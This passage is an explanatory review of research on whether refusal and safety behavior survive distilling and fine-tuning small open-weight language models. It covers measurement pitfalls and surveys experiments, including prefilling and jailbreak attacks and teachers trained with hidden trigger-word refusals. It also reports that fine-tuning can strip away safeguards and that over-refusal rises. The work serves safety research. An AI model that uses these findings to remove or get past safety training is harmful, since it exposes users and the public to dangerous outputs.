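# Whether Safety Behavior Survives Distillation and Fine-Tuning into Smaller Open Models

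## What safety behavior is, and how it can be passed on or lost

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies run the most capable models in data centers and sell access to them. Small models, with a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), can run on a single graphics card. Many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters, run the model and alter it. Developers often improve a small model by training it on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. People who download the small model often train it further on data for their own task, which is called fine-tuning.

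Both steps are meant to improve skill. But the large model at the start of the chain has usually also learned to refuse certain requests, and it isn't obvious that the smaller model will inherit this behavior. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, warns that people who copy a model without permission may get its capabilities without its safety measures. The same can happen to well-meaning people who have permission, and a test of skill would not reveal that the safety measures were missing.

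### Refusal, harm avoidance and honesty

Researchers study refusal more than any other safety behavior. For example, a model refuses when it declines to tell a user how to make a weapon. Safety tests have traditionally treated refusal as the only right answer to such a request. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer view that a model may also answer safely, by explaining the risks and pointing to help without giving usable detail.

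Harm avoidance differs from refusal in that nobody asks for anything forbidden. For example, a model running an operation may have to choose between meeting its target and sparing people a stated risk of injury. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to accept harm in such dilemmas. On ManagerBench, which tests these choices, the share of cases in which it avoided the harmful option fell from 51% to 25%. Its compliance with openly harmful requests rose from 4.5% to 5.5% on one standard test and from 29% to 31% on another, but neither change was statistically significant. A model can therefore score about the same on refusal tests even after it has become much more likely to choose harmful options.

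Honesty covers truthfulness (giving the true answer even when a false one is popular), calibration (being right about 80% of the time when reporting 80% confidence) and admitting ignorance. A model that refuses every request for a bomb recipe may still make up a court case. Refusal tests can't detect this, because measuring honesty requires questions that have known answers or no answer at all.

Most safety training happens in post-training, after a model has learned to predict huge amounts of text in pretraining. Developers show the model sample answers, push it toward the answers that raters prefer, or reward good behavior through reinforcement learning. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Native Safety Travel?* that the safety part of post-training uses fairly little data and often changes the weights only modestly. They work with a rarer alternative, safety pretraining.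 The makers of SafeLM-1.7B, a small model trained this way, scored web documents for risk, rewrote the moderately unsafe ones with more context, and turned the worst into refusal dialogues and educational articles. Some of a commercial product's safety also comes from a guard model, a separate classifier that screens inputs and outputs and that a student model does not inherit.

### How distillation works

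Response-based distillation is fine-tuning in which a smaller model, the student, learns only from text that a larger model, the teacher, wrote. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini, saved its answers and trained three small models to reproduce them. They had to rely on the text of the answers because OpenAI did not expose o1-mini's token probabilities.

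Logit-based distillation gives the student more. At each position the teacher computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the student learns to match the whole list. If the teacher would open with a refusal 70% of the time and with a cautious explanation 30% of the time, the student gets both facts, where a single written answer would have contained only one of them. The standard objective, which training makes as small as it can, is

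L = (1 − α)·L_CE + α·L_KD

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to each token of a reference answer, so it is large when that probability is small. L_KD measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses. At α = 0, only L_CE remains, which is ordinary fine-tuning. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) sets α to 0.5.

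The usual distance for L_KD is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. Write p(v) for the teacher's probability of token v and q(v) for the student's, and sum over all tokens:

Forward KL: D(p‖q) = Σ p(v)·log(p(v)/q(v))

Reverse KL: D(q‖p) = Σ q(v)·log(q(v)/p(v))

Forward KL penalizes the student for giving too little probability to outputs the teacher is likely to produce, while reverse KL penalizes it for giving too much to outputs the teacher is unlikely to produce. If the teacher gives 99% to a token that opens a refusal and 1% to one that opens a compliant answer, and the student is split evenly between them, forward KL is about 0.64 and reverse KL about 1.61 (with natural logarithms). Reverse KL is higher because the student puts half its probability on the compliant token, which the teacher almost rules out. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large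 Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that training on the teacher's full probabilities with cross-entropy is equivalent to minimizing forward KL, because the two differ only by the teacher's own entropy, which the student can't affect.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores it token by token. In the version that Shang and colleagues use, training minimizes the reverse KL summed along the student's own text. This matters for safety when, for example, the student has already written the first line of a phishing email. A safe teacher's own answers would probably never contain that line, so they don't show how to back out of it, whereas on-policy scoring applies at exactly that point. However, Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance once the student's text has gone wrong.

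None of these losses includes a term for safety. The student can learn safety behavior only from the prompts and the teacher's outputs, and if the prompts are all algebra problems, the data will contain no refusals.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of a finished model. Most people who tune small models use something cheaper, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W0 fixed and learns a correction to it:

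W = W0 + BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r (the rank) is a small number such as 16. With a rank of 16 and a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, W0 contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 131,072, under 1% as many. Zhang and colleagues used rank 16 and trained about 0.5% of each model's parameters.

Freezing W0 does not protect the safety training stored in it. The model computes with W, which includes BA, and BA can shift the output on any prompt, including harmful ones that never appeared in the tuning data. Freezing W0 does make the tuning reversible, because deleting BA restores the original model.

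### Three questions that need three baselines

"Did safety survive?" can mean several things, and papers with near-identical titles often answer different ones.

If the student starts with no safety training, the question is whether it picks up the teacher's safety behavior. The baseline is the same student before distillation, and the target is the teacher's score. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) illustrates why a reader needs both numbers. It trained Llama-3 8B on the answers of Meditron-7B, a medical model, and tested each on 50 harmful medical prompts. Llama-3 8B gave unsafe answers to 23 prompts before distillation and 43 afterward, while the teacher gave unsafe answers to 33. Compared only with the teacher, the student looks like an imperfect copy, but the baseline shows that it became much less safe after distillation.

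If the student already refuses harmful requests, as the chat versions of most well-known small models do, the question is instead whether it stays safe while learning something else. The baseline is again the student before distillation, but the teacher's score hardly matters. A more useful second comparison is the same student trained on the same data without a teacher. Budathoki and colleagues distilled Gemma-2-2B-IT on harmless instructions formatted in its chat template (the control tokens that mark who is speaking), and its compliance with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench rose from 16% to 51%. Plain fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 53%, so the increase seems to have come from the training itself rather than the teacher.

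When a user fine-tunes a finished small model, the baseline is the model as released, whatever its history. Shang and colleagues report the rate of harmful compliance after fine-tuning minus the rate before. Fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the rate by 5.0 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student distilled from SafeLM, and by 11.6 points for a model whose safety came from post-training alone. The difference measures how well safety behavior survives fine-tuning, but not how safe the model is, so a model that complied with 60% of harmful requests both before and after would score zero, the same as a safe model that didn't change.

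### How researchers measure survival

In the basic test, researchers send the model a list of harmful requests and have an automated judge, usually another language model, decide which answers comply. The share that do is the harmful-compliance rate, which papers mostly call the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate, even when the test involves no attack. The lists vary a lot in size. Budathoki and colleagues used 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, while SORRY-Bench has 440 across 44 categories and the multilingual MultiJail has 3,150. Some studies also examine the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers.

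A model that refuses every request scores a perfect 0%, so a decent study also measures over-refusal. XSTest does this with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *SafeSteer* (2026) used 805 ordinary instructions and found that the teacher, which had been steered toward refusing, refused nearly all of them, but the student did not inherit this over-refusal.

The weak part of measuring safety is the judge, which decides whether an answer is harmful. The crudest judges search for stock refusal phrases and count any answer without one as harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) used this method for one of its well-known results, in which the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers counted as harmful rose from 0.8% to 20.2% after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. Newer judges assess the content of the answer. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort answers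 into safe, unsafe and invalid, and in a sample of 300 it marked 150 as unsafe, while human raters marked 136.

Even a good judge distorts a low rate, as the formula in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, makes plain. Let θ be the true harmful-compliance rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then

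θ·s + (1 − θ)·f

With θ = 5%, s = 90% and f = 10%, the reported rate will be 14%, nearly three times the true rate. A researcher who knows s and f from human-labeled examples can recover the true rate by computing (reported rate − f)/(s − f), which here gives 5%.

When the same judge scores a model before and after training, the judge's error cancels only if it errs equally often both times. If fine-tuning changes the model's style so that f rises from 10% to 15%, the reported rate climbs from 14% to almost 19% with no change in behavior. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a comparison of two models on biology questions where correcting both with one shared estimate of the judge's errors gave a high-confidence result in the wrong direction.

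Safety scores can be especially misleading for fine-tuned models. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, it began answering harmful prompts with single letters, many of which the judge marked unsafe. The most accurate version of the model scored 49% harmful, up from 27% before tuning, but the single-letter answers probably inflated the higher figure. The researchers also found that the result can depend on the test. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model tuned on school mathematics was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful prompts.

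*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four common judges did little better than chance when checked against 6,642 human labels. But the human raters saw only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore describes hard cases and shouldn't be taken as the error rate on a whole test.

### Why small tests mislead

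Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's harmful-compliance rate on MultiJail rose from 5.7% to 8.3% after distillation. That is an increase of 2.6 percentage points, or 46% in relative terms, and the relative figure makes the change sound larger.

Some of a measured difference between two rates could be due to luck in the choice of prompts, and the standard error estimates how much. For a rate p on n independent prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two rates, it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. About 95% of the time, the measured difference is within 1.96 standard errors of the true difference.

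| Prompts | Measured rise | 95% margin | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.6 points | ±10.0 points | −7.4 to +12.6 |
| 3,000 | 2.6 points | ±1.3 points | +1.3 to +3.9 |

With 50 prompts, the whole effect is about one extra harmful answer, four instead of three, so the data are consistent with either a large improvement or a large decline in safety. With 3,000 prompts, the increase in harmful answers is clearly distinguishable from zero. Fifty prompts are still enough to detect a collapse in safety. The medical student model gave 43 unsafe answers, up from its original 23, and that difference of 40 percentage points is far larger than the margin of error.

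The formula also breaks down on small tests when the measured rate is near 0% or 100%, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns. If a model complies with none of 50 prompts, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, but a model with a true compliance rate of almost 6% would produce the same result one time in twenty.

The 3,000 prompts may also provide less information than 3,000 independent ones would. MultiJail is about 315 requests in ten languages, and a model that falls for a request in Thai may well fall for it in Korean. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), related questions can make the true standard error more than three times the one calculated as if they were independent. Tripling the margin here gives ±3.9 points, which is larger than the rise. However, using the same prompts before and after usually narrows the margin, so the table's second row is a rough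 guide.

Chance in training also affects how often a model complies with harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model several times, changing only the random seed. On the same 440 prompts, the model from one run complied with 73% of the harmful requests and the model from another with 82%.

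## Experiments that train a small model on a teacher's refusals

Training small models to copy a safe model's refusals, in order to make them safer, has had mixed results. Some students became several times more likely to comply with harmful requests, while others almost stopped complying. Distillation should be most likely to pass on safety in these experiments, because the training data consist of answers to harmful or sensitive requests.

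### Copying o1-mini's answers in ten languages

Developers do most of their safety training in English, so people can often get past it by translating a harmful request into a less common language. Zhang and colleagues hoped to fix this weakness in small models by training them on answers from o1-mini, which complied with only 3.1% of the requests in MultiJail, a ten-language test set. The training prompts came from XSafety, a set of 28,190 prompts covering 14 kinds of harm, and each student went through the answers twice. Six of MultiJail's languages don't appear in XSafety, so the test also measured whether refusals would carry over to new languages.

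All three students scored worse in the main run. Harmful compliance rose from 5.0% to 21.6% in Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% in Qwen3-8B and from 12.5% to 13.9% in Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the training with different random seeds. Gemma averaged 19.7% over five runs and Qwen 8.6%, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 0.3 points, so neither rise was a fluke. Llama's probably was. Its four runs gave 13.9%, 11.9%, 11.7% and 12.0%, which average 12.4%, almost exactly where it started. (The paper prints 12.73%, apparently with two digits of 12.37% swapped.)

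Llama's share of safe answers still fell, from 77.3% to an average of 73.4%, because it gave more answers that the judge marked invalid, meaning incoherent or irrelevant. The harmful-compliance rate counts invalid answers as harmless, so giving more of them can make a model look safer.

The opposite happened to Qwen. Before training, 87% of its answers in Swahili were invalid. Training cut that share by about ten points and raised the share of unsafe answers by about the same amount. Roughly 70% of Qwen's extra unsafe answers were in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, so part of its decline in safety came from learning to write these languages well enough to comply. This doesn't explain Gemma's decline, because its rate of unsafe answers rose by 14 points even across Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

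Using LoRA doesn't explain the result either. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of Gemma's parameters instead, harmful compliance rose to 19.8%, close to the 21.6% with LoRA. They also varied the number of training passes from one to five and lowered the learning rate (the size of each training step) by up to a factor of 20, but no setting made the students safer overall.

### Boundary refusals

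o1-mini often did something more complicated than refuse. When a prompt asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, it wrote three paragraphs that mentioned the Autobahn and lower unemployment and explained why they couldn't be separated from a genocidal regime. The Gemma student answered the same prompt by listing ideas of Hitler's that had resonated with Germans, including anti-Semitism, which it did call deeply racist. It had copied the format of a careful answer and lost much of the care.

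Zhang and colleagues use the term "boundary refusals" for answers like o1-mini's, which are technically safe but discuss the harmful subject closely. A separate model, Gemma-3-12B, labeled 33.1% of o1-mini's 28,190 answers as boundary refusals, 57.2% as simple refusals and 9.7% as neither. The researchers then trained the students again on the simple refusals alone.

| Student | Measure | Before | All answers | Simple refusals only |
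|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful compliance | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| | GSM8K accuracy | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful compliance | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| | GSM8K accuracy | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Harmful compliance | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| | GSM8K accuracy | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |

Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they began, and Gemma's rise shrank by more than half. This is the paper's most useful result because it suggests that filtering can turn a harmful training set into a helpful one.

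The experiment is weaker evidence about boundary refusals in particular. Keeping only the simple refusals also removed the 2,734 answers labeled "neither", a category that includes outright compliance with the harmful request. It also cut the dataset to 16,115 examples, so the students trained for fewer steps. Removing only the boundary refusals, or removing 12,000 answers at random, would show how much each change contributed. Boundary refusals can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma still became more than twice as likely to comply when trained without them.

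Zhang and colleagues offer two other explanations. One, which they didn't test, is that students magnify small flaws in the teacher. The other is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases older skills. Their evidence for forgetting is that the students scored lower on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. But the scores of students trained on simple refusals fell about as much, and two of those three students became safer, so whatever lowered their math scores did not by itself weaken their refusals.

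### Whether size explains the spread

Gemma-2-2B, the smallest student, lost the most safety, possibly because a two-billion-parameter model is too small to learn the teacher's refusals. To test this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on three larger models. Harmful compliance rose from 3.2% to 11.6% in Llama-2-13B, from 4.8% to 11.6% in Gemma-3-12B and from 6.9% to 7.7% in Qwen3-14B.

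They conclude that model family explains the differences in safety loss more plausibly than size does. The larger Llama lost far more safety than the smaller one, which a simple effect of size does not easily explain. But the models within the Llama and Gemma pairs also differ in generation and training. Only the two Qwen3 models allow a fairly clean comparison of size, and the larger one lost less safety (0.85 points against 2.6).

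A student's initial safety may matter as much as its size or family. Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-13B and Gemma-3-12B started between 3.2% and 12.5%, and all three finished between 11.6% and 13.9%. Perhaps the training data move each student toward a similar level of safety, in which case the safest students would lose the most. Six models are too few to establish this, and Gemma-2-2B finished far above the others.

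### Written answers and token probabilities

Zhang and colleagues had expected logit-based distillation to work better than copying written answers, but they changed their minds after reading *To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They report that the paper found both kinds of distillation can make a student less safe, with about 50% more degradation from the logit-based kind. The paper ties the damage partly to greater uncertainty in the student's token choices on safety tests.

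Zhang and colleagues list the paper as under review, but ICLR has since made its decisions, accepting 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions. It is unclear whether this paper was accepted, rejected or withdrawn, so its 50% figure deserves little weight for now.

A cleaner comparison comes from Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained teachers to give a fixed refusal whenever a prompt contained certain common words, such as "difference" and "many", and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers refused at least 99% of the prompts with these triggers. The researchers then distilled them into students on ordinary instructions:

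| Student | Teacher | Refusals after copying written answers | Refusals after copying probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | Gemma-4B | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Students trained on the teacher's probabilities learned much of the refusal behavior, while those trained on its written answers learned almost none. The smaller student in each family inherited less. A refusal that depends on a few words is much simpler than a judgment about harm, so these percentages are a poor guide to how well real safety behavior would transfer. But they make it unlikely that logit-based distillation is simply worse at passing on refusals.

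Both findings could be true if training on the teacher's probabilities passes on more of all its behavior, including its small chance of complying with harmful requests. The choice of prompts would then matter a lot. Budathoki and colleagues found that logit-based distillation on harmless tasks erodes refusals.

### Distilling the reasoning behind a refusal

A one-line refusal doesn't include the reason the request was harmful, so the student may not recognize the same request in disguise. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues tried to fix this by training small models on a teacher's reasoning as well as its answer.

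The researchers started with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past a model's safeguards. They sorted the prompts by type of harm and gave each one to the teacher with a written policy for that type. The teacher reasoned about the request and then answered it. The researchers used a guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to remove examples with harmful answers. They also deleted the policies from the training prompts, so the student had to learn to reason as if it had read them.

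After this phase the student reasoned about nearly everything, including harmless questions, which is slow on a phone. So Shi and colleagues ran the original small model on another 10,000 disguised harmful requests to find which kinds of disguise fooled it. They then trained the student to reason about 1,500 requests that had fooled the original model, and to answer directly on 1,000 plainly harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary tasks. The finished students reasoned about roughly 80% of the disguised requests in the WildJailbreak benchmark, under 5% of the plainly harmful requests in the StrongReject benchmark, and none of the general-knowledge and mathematics questions.

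This table gives harmful compliance on WildJailbreak. "Short answers" means training on the teacher's final answers to the same harmful prompts, without its reasoning.

| Student | Original | Short answers | Reasoning on every prompt | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |

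The short-answer column is the most relevant to Zhang and colleagues' result. Copying a teacher's answers without its reasoning lowered harmful compliance in all three students on all four of Shi and colleagues' safety benchmarks. These include StrongReject, where the students' compliance rates started below 5%, so the method can work even when the starting rate is low.

The EASE column probably overstates the method's benefit, because the 1,500 disguised requests came from WildJailbreak's training set. On malicious requests from real conversations with ChatGPT, the improvement was smaller but still large, with the three students' rates falling from 29–40% to 8–12%. Llama-Guard-3-8B did both the filtering and the scoring, so any type of harm it overlooks would be missing from the results. The study also reports no test of over-refusal, which matters a lot because the method trains students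 to be suspicious of requests.

Shi and colleagues also compared teachers for their 1.5-billion-parameter student. Reasoning models were better teachers than chat models, even when the researchers prompted the chat models to reason. The best teacher was a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled from its large reasoning model R1. It beat both a 32-billion-parameter version and R1. Shi and colleagues suspect that R1's reasoning is too complex for a small student to copy. A seven-billion-parameter teacher was too weak. It sometimes complied with harmful requests, and its students did worse even after the guard model had removed those answers. The exact ranking is uncertain because the test used only 250 prompts, but the results do not support the idea that the most capable teacher is the best one.

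### The safety tax

Safety training often makes a model worse at other things, a loss researchers call the safety tax. Zhang and colleagues' students lost between 4 and 9 points on GSM8K. The EASE students stayed within half a point of their original scores, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 4 points when trained on short answers.

Safety training may damage a model's reasoning, which can be an especially serious loss for reasoning models because that ability is their main selling point. Two public datasets, SafeChain and STAR-1, are designed to avoid this by showing safe behavior inside long chains of reasoning. SafeChain has 40,000 examples written by a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model and includes harmless prompts. STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, generated from written safety policies and selected by a judge model.

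Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained five reasoning models on SafeChain. Four became safer, but the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, also became much worse at mathematics, science and coding. Its average harmful compliance over three benchmarks fell from 65.9% to 46.7%, while its average score on those subjects fell from 51.7% to 39.1%.

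Harmful compliance rose from 27.3% to 34.0% in Qwen3-8B, which was the safest model before training. It complied less with the disguised requests in WildJailbreak but much more with plain ones, and its compliance on StrongReject rose from 5.3% to 19.6%. The range across the five students narrowed from 27–73% before training to 34–51% after. This suggests that training on a fixed set of answers can make a safe student less safe as well as make an unsafe one safer.

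### Making the student its own teacher

Many small models comply with a harmful request on its own but refuse it when the prompt includes a warning about it. These models already have some ability to refuse, so training only needs to make them refuse without the warning. A method called ThinkSafe uses this ability. It instructs a model to refuse harmful requests, filters the refusals with a guard model, and then trains the same model on them with the instruction removed.

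Fu and colleagues go a step further with OPSA, which combines this idea with on-policy distillation. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student that sees an extra instruction. For harmful prompts, the instruction includes the line "Your only allowed action is to refuse." For harmless prompts, it tells the teacher to help and not to add disclaimers. The student sees only the prompt, and the teacher scores the answer it writes. Training minimizes

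Σ_t D(p(· | c, x, y_<t), q(· | x, y_<t))

where x is the prompt, c the extra instruction, y_<t the student's text before token t, p the teacher's probabilities and q the student's. D is the average of forward and reverse KL.

In a test on 500 answers to harmful prompts, Fu and colleagues found that the teacher and the untrained student differed most over the first ten tokens, on words such as "Sure" and "Here". The loss is close to zero where the two already match, so OPSA changes little there. Ordinary training on written answers weights every token equally, including the hundreds that have nothing to do with whether the model refuses.

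The method fails if the instruction doesn't change the teacher's behavior. Fu and colleagues therefore measure each instruction's teacher flip rate before training:

flip rate = (harmful prompts whose answer changes from unsafe to safe when the instruction is added) / (all harmful prompts)

An answer that was already safe can't flip, so the flip rate can't exceed the model's original harmful-compliance rate. The researchers generated 30 candidate instructions and trained on three that covered the range of flip rates. For Qwen3-0.6B, the flip rates were 11%, 71% and 78%, and after training, average harmful compliance on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was 73%, 11% and 5% respectively. Higher flip rates also went with lower harmful compliance in the other two models tested. With only three instructions per model, this order would occur by chance one time in six, but seeing it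 in all three models is fairly convincing.

In Fu and colleagues' averages, over-refusal appears to rise with the flip rate, although they write that a higher flip rate brought no matching increase. When they replaced the weakest instruction with the strongest, Qwen3-0.6B's refusal rate on the harmless prompts in one benchmark rose from 0.3% to 23.5%.

The main experiment compared OPSA with SafeChain and ThinkSafe, using prompts from the same pool. Each cell below gives average harmful compliance, then the average score on mathematics, science and coding.

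| Model | Original | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% / 51.7% | 46.7% / 39.1% | 19.0% / 44.3% | 15.4% / 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% / 71.4% | 40.5% / 66.3% | 13.8% / 67.8% | 3.9% / 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% / 84.0% | 34.0% / 84.3% | 1.1% / 83.3% | 1.9% / 86.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% / 61.2% | 51.1% / 59.8% | 42.0% / 57.6% | 32.3% / 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% / 73.0% | 34.4% / 69.5% | 10.0% / 71.1% | 8.8% / 71.8% |

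OPSA seems to nearly eliminate the safety tax on average, but scores on both mathematics tests fell in all five models, by as much as 11.6 points for Qwen3-0.6B. The average score rose for two models, entirely because of gains in coding. The mathematics losses are consistent with *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, in which Kim, Luo and colleagues found that self-distillation can hurt mathematical reasoning. A teacher with extra information expresses less uncertainty, and a student that copies its confidence does worse on unfamiliar problems.

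OPSA also increased over-refusal in every model. The worst case was Qwen3-1.7B, which went from refusing none of the harmless prompts in one benchmark to refusing 21%.

Results against determined attackers were mixed. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and has the model continue. This worked on Qwen3-8B 13% of the time before training and never afterward, as one might expect from a method that acts mostly on the first few tokens. An attack in which another model kept rewriting the request in response to feedback still succeeded 12.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for ThinkSafe. Human-written jailbreaks worked in only 0.7% of attempts on the same model, but 62% of the 159 harmful requests got through with at least one of them.

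### Changing only a few tokens

*SafeSteer* also uses a copy of the student as the teacher, but without an instruction. Its researchers find the refusal direction by comparing the model's activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts. They then add this direction to the activations at one layer, for every token:

h* = h + d

where h is the original activation and d the refusal direction. The steered copy refuses almost everything. For Qwen2.5-7B it complied with 0.00% of harmful requests on average across seven benchmarks, while a copy that merely had a safety instruction complied with 4.46%, about the same as the original model. That is the problem the flip rate is meant to catch.

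A teacher that refuses everything would normally ruin the student. *SafeSteer* avoids this by restricting the reverse KL loss to 50 tokens whose probability the steering raises most consistently, such as "Sorry", "illegal" and "harmful":

Σ_{v∈S} q(v)·log(q(v)/p(v))

where S is the set of 50 tokens. The student trains on its own answers to just 100 harmful prompts. Average harmful compliance fell from 4.6% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.9% to 0.9% in Qwen3-4B, but the gains were small for Llama-3.2-3B (5.3% to 4.1%) and negligible for Llama-3-8B (3.75% to 3.54%). No model lost more than 0.75 points of general capability.

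Capability drops little largely because *SafeSteer* restricts the training loss to 50 tokens. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 45.6% on mathematics and coding before training and 44.9% after *SafeSteer*, but only 41.1% when the loss covered the whole vocabulary.

But choosing the wrong tokens can make the student much less safe. When the tokens were picked from text written by the unsteered Llama-3-8B, the list filled up with line breaks. The student learned to insert blank lines instead of refusing, and its compliance on JailbreakBench rose from 1% to 75%. Safety training can also increase harmful compliance without any distillation. Training this model on a mixture of human preferences for helpful and for safe answers, a common alternative, raised its average harmful compliance from 3.75% to 15.8%.

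In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) leave the model's weights unchanged and distill safety into a soft prompt, a short series of trained vectors that the model processes before the user's text. They report that this balances safety and usefulness better than LoRA and needs little extra memory.

### Which design choices matter

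Training on a very safe teacher's answers does not always make a student safer. o1-mini was safer than all of its students, but training on its unfiltered answers made most of them less safe. Students became safer when the teacher was a mid-sized reasoning model, or a copy of the student that had complied with harmful requests until it was given the right instruction.

Fu and colleagues' table allows a rough comparison of how much the choice of training answers and the training objective each affect safety. Averaged over the five models, harmful compliance was 54% originally, 41% after SafeChain, 17% after ThinkSafe and 12% after OPSA. SafeChain and ThinkSafe both train on written answers, so replacing an outside teacher's answers with the student's own filtered refusals reduced harmful compliance by about 24 points. Replacing written answers with token-by-token scoring, as OPSA does, reduced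 it by another 5. The objective therefore seems to matter less for safety than the choice of answers, although it did more to preserve reasoning.

The 24-point difference reflects two changes, because ThinkSafe's answers were written in the student's own style and in response to an instruction to refuse. Zhang and colleagues' follow-up suggests that the instruction matters, since o1-mini's simple refusals made two students safer despite being in another model's style. EASE worked well with long answers, so length isn't necessarily a problem. But its teacher followed an explicit policy and a guard model checked every answer, so the student's examples followed a consistent rule for when to refuse. A boundary refusal gives the student an example of discussing a dangerous subject, but much subtler clues about where to stop.

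The presence of harmless examples in the training data doesn't explain why some experiments worked and others failed. Training on SafeChain, which includes such examples, made Qwen3-8B less safe, while *SafeSteer* and Shi and colleagues' short-answer training worked without them.

Language may explain some of the difference, since none of the successful studies tested on MultiJail, and a method that works in English might still fail in Swahili. But rare languages are unlikely to be the main cause, because Gemma declined sharply in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. A good way to settle the question would be to keep Zhang and colleagues' prompts, students and tests, but replace o1-mini's answers with refusals that each student wrote under instruction. If Gemma still became less safe, the cause would be the prompts or the student, and a better teacher wouldn't help.

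## What happens to refusals when only skills are distilled

Most developers who distill a model want to pass on a skill, such as following instructions or solving math problems. The training data contain ordinary tasks and the teacher's answers, so the student isn't trained to refuse. A student that already refused harmful requests usually refuses them less often afterward. The drop in refusal rate ranges from almost nothing to 40 percentage points, depending on the model, the test and even the formatting of the training data.

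### Distilling on harmless instructions

Budathoki and colleagues distilled three chat models into smaller chat models from the same family: Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B into Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B. All three students had already had safety training. They were trained with LoRA and logit-based distillation on 11,435 examples from Dolly, a public collection of everyday instructions such as "What percussion instruments are easy to learn?" Each student went through the examples eight times.

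The researchers trained two versions of each student. The first used examples in the chat template of the student's model family. The second used the same text in a plain format, with headings for the instruction and the response but no control tokens. They then tested both versions in the chat template, as an ordinary user would run them. This table gives the harmful-compliance rates.

| Student | Training | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
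|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.0% | 7.3% | 26.7% | 12.2% |
| | Plain format | 3.1% | 6.0% | 27.4% | 29.8% |
| | Chat template | 5.0% | 8.8% | 30.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 0.0% | 1.5% | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| | Plain format | 0.0% | 1.5% | 19.2% | 14.3% |
| | Chat template | 4.0% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 19.6% |
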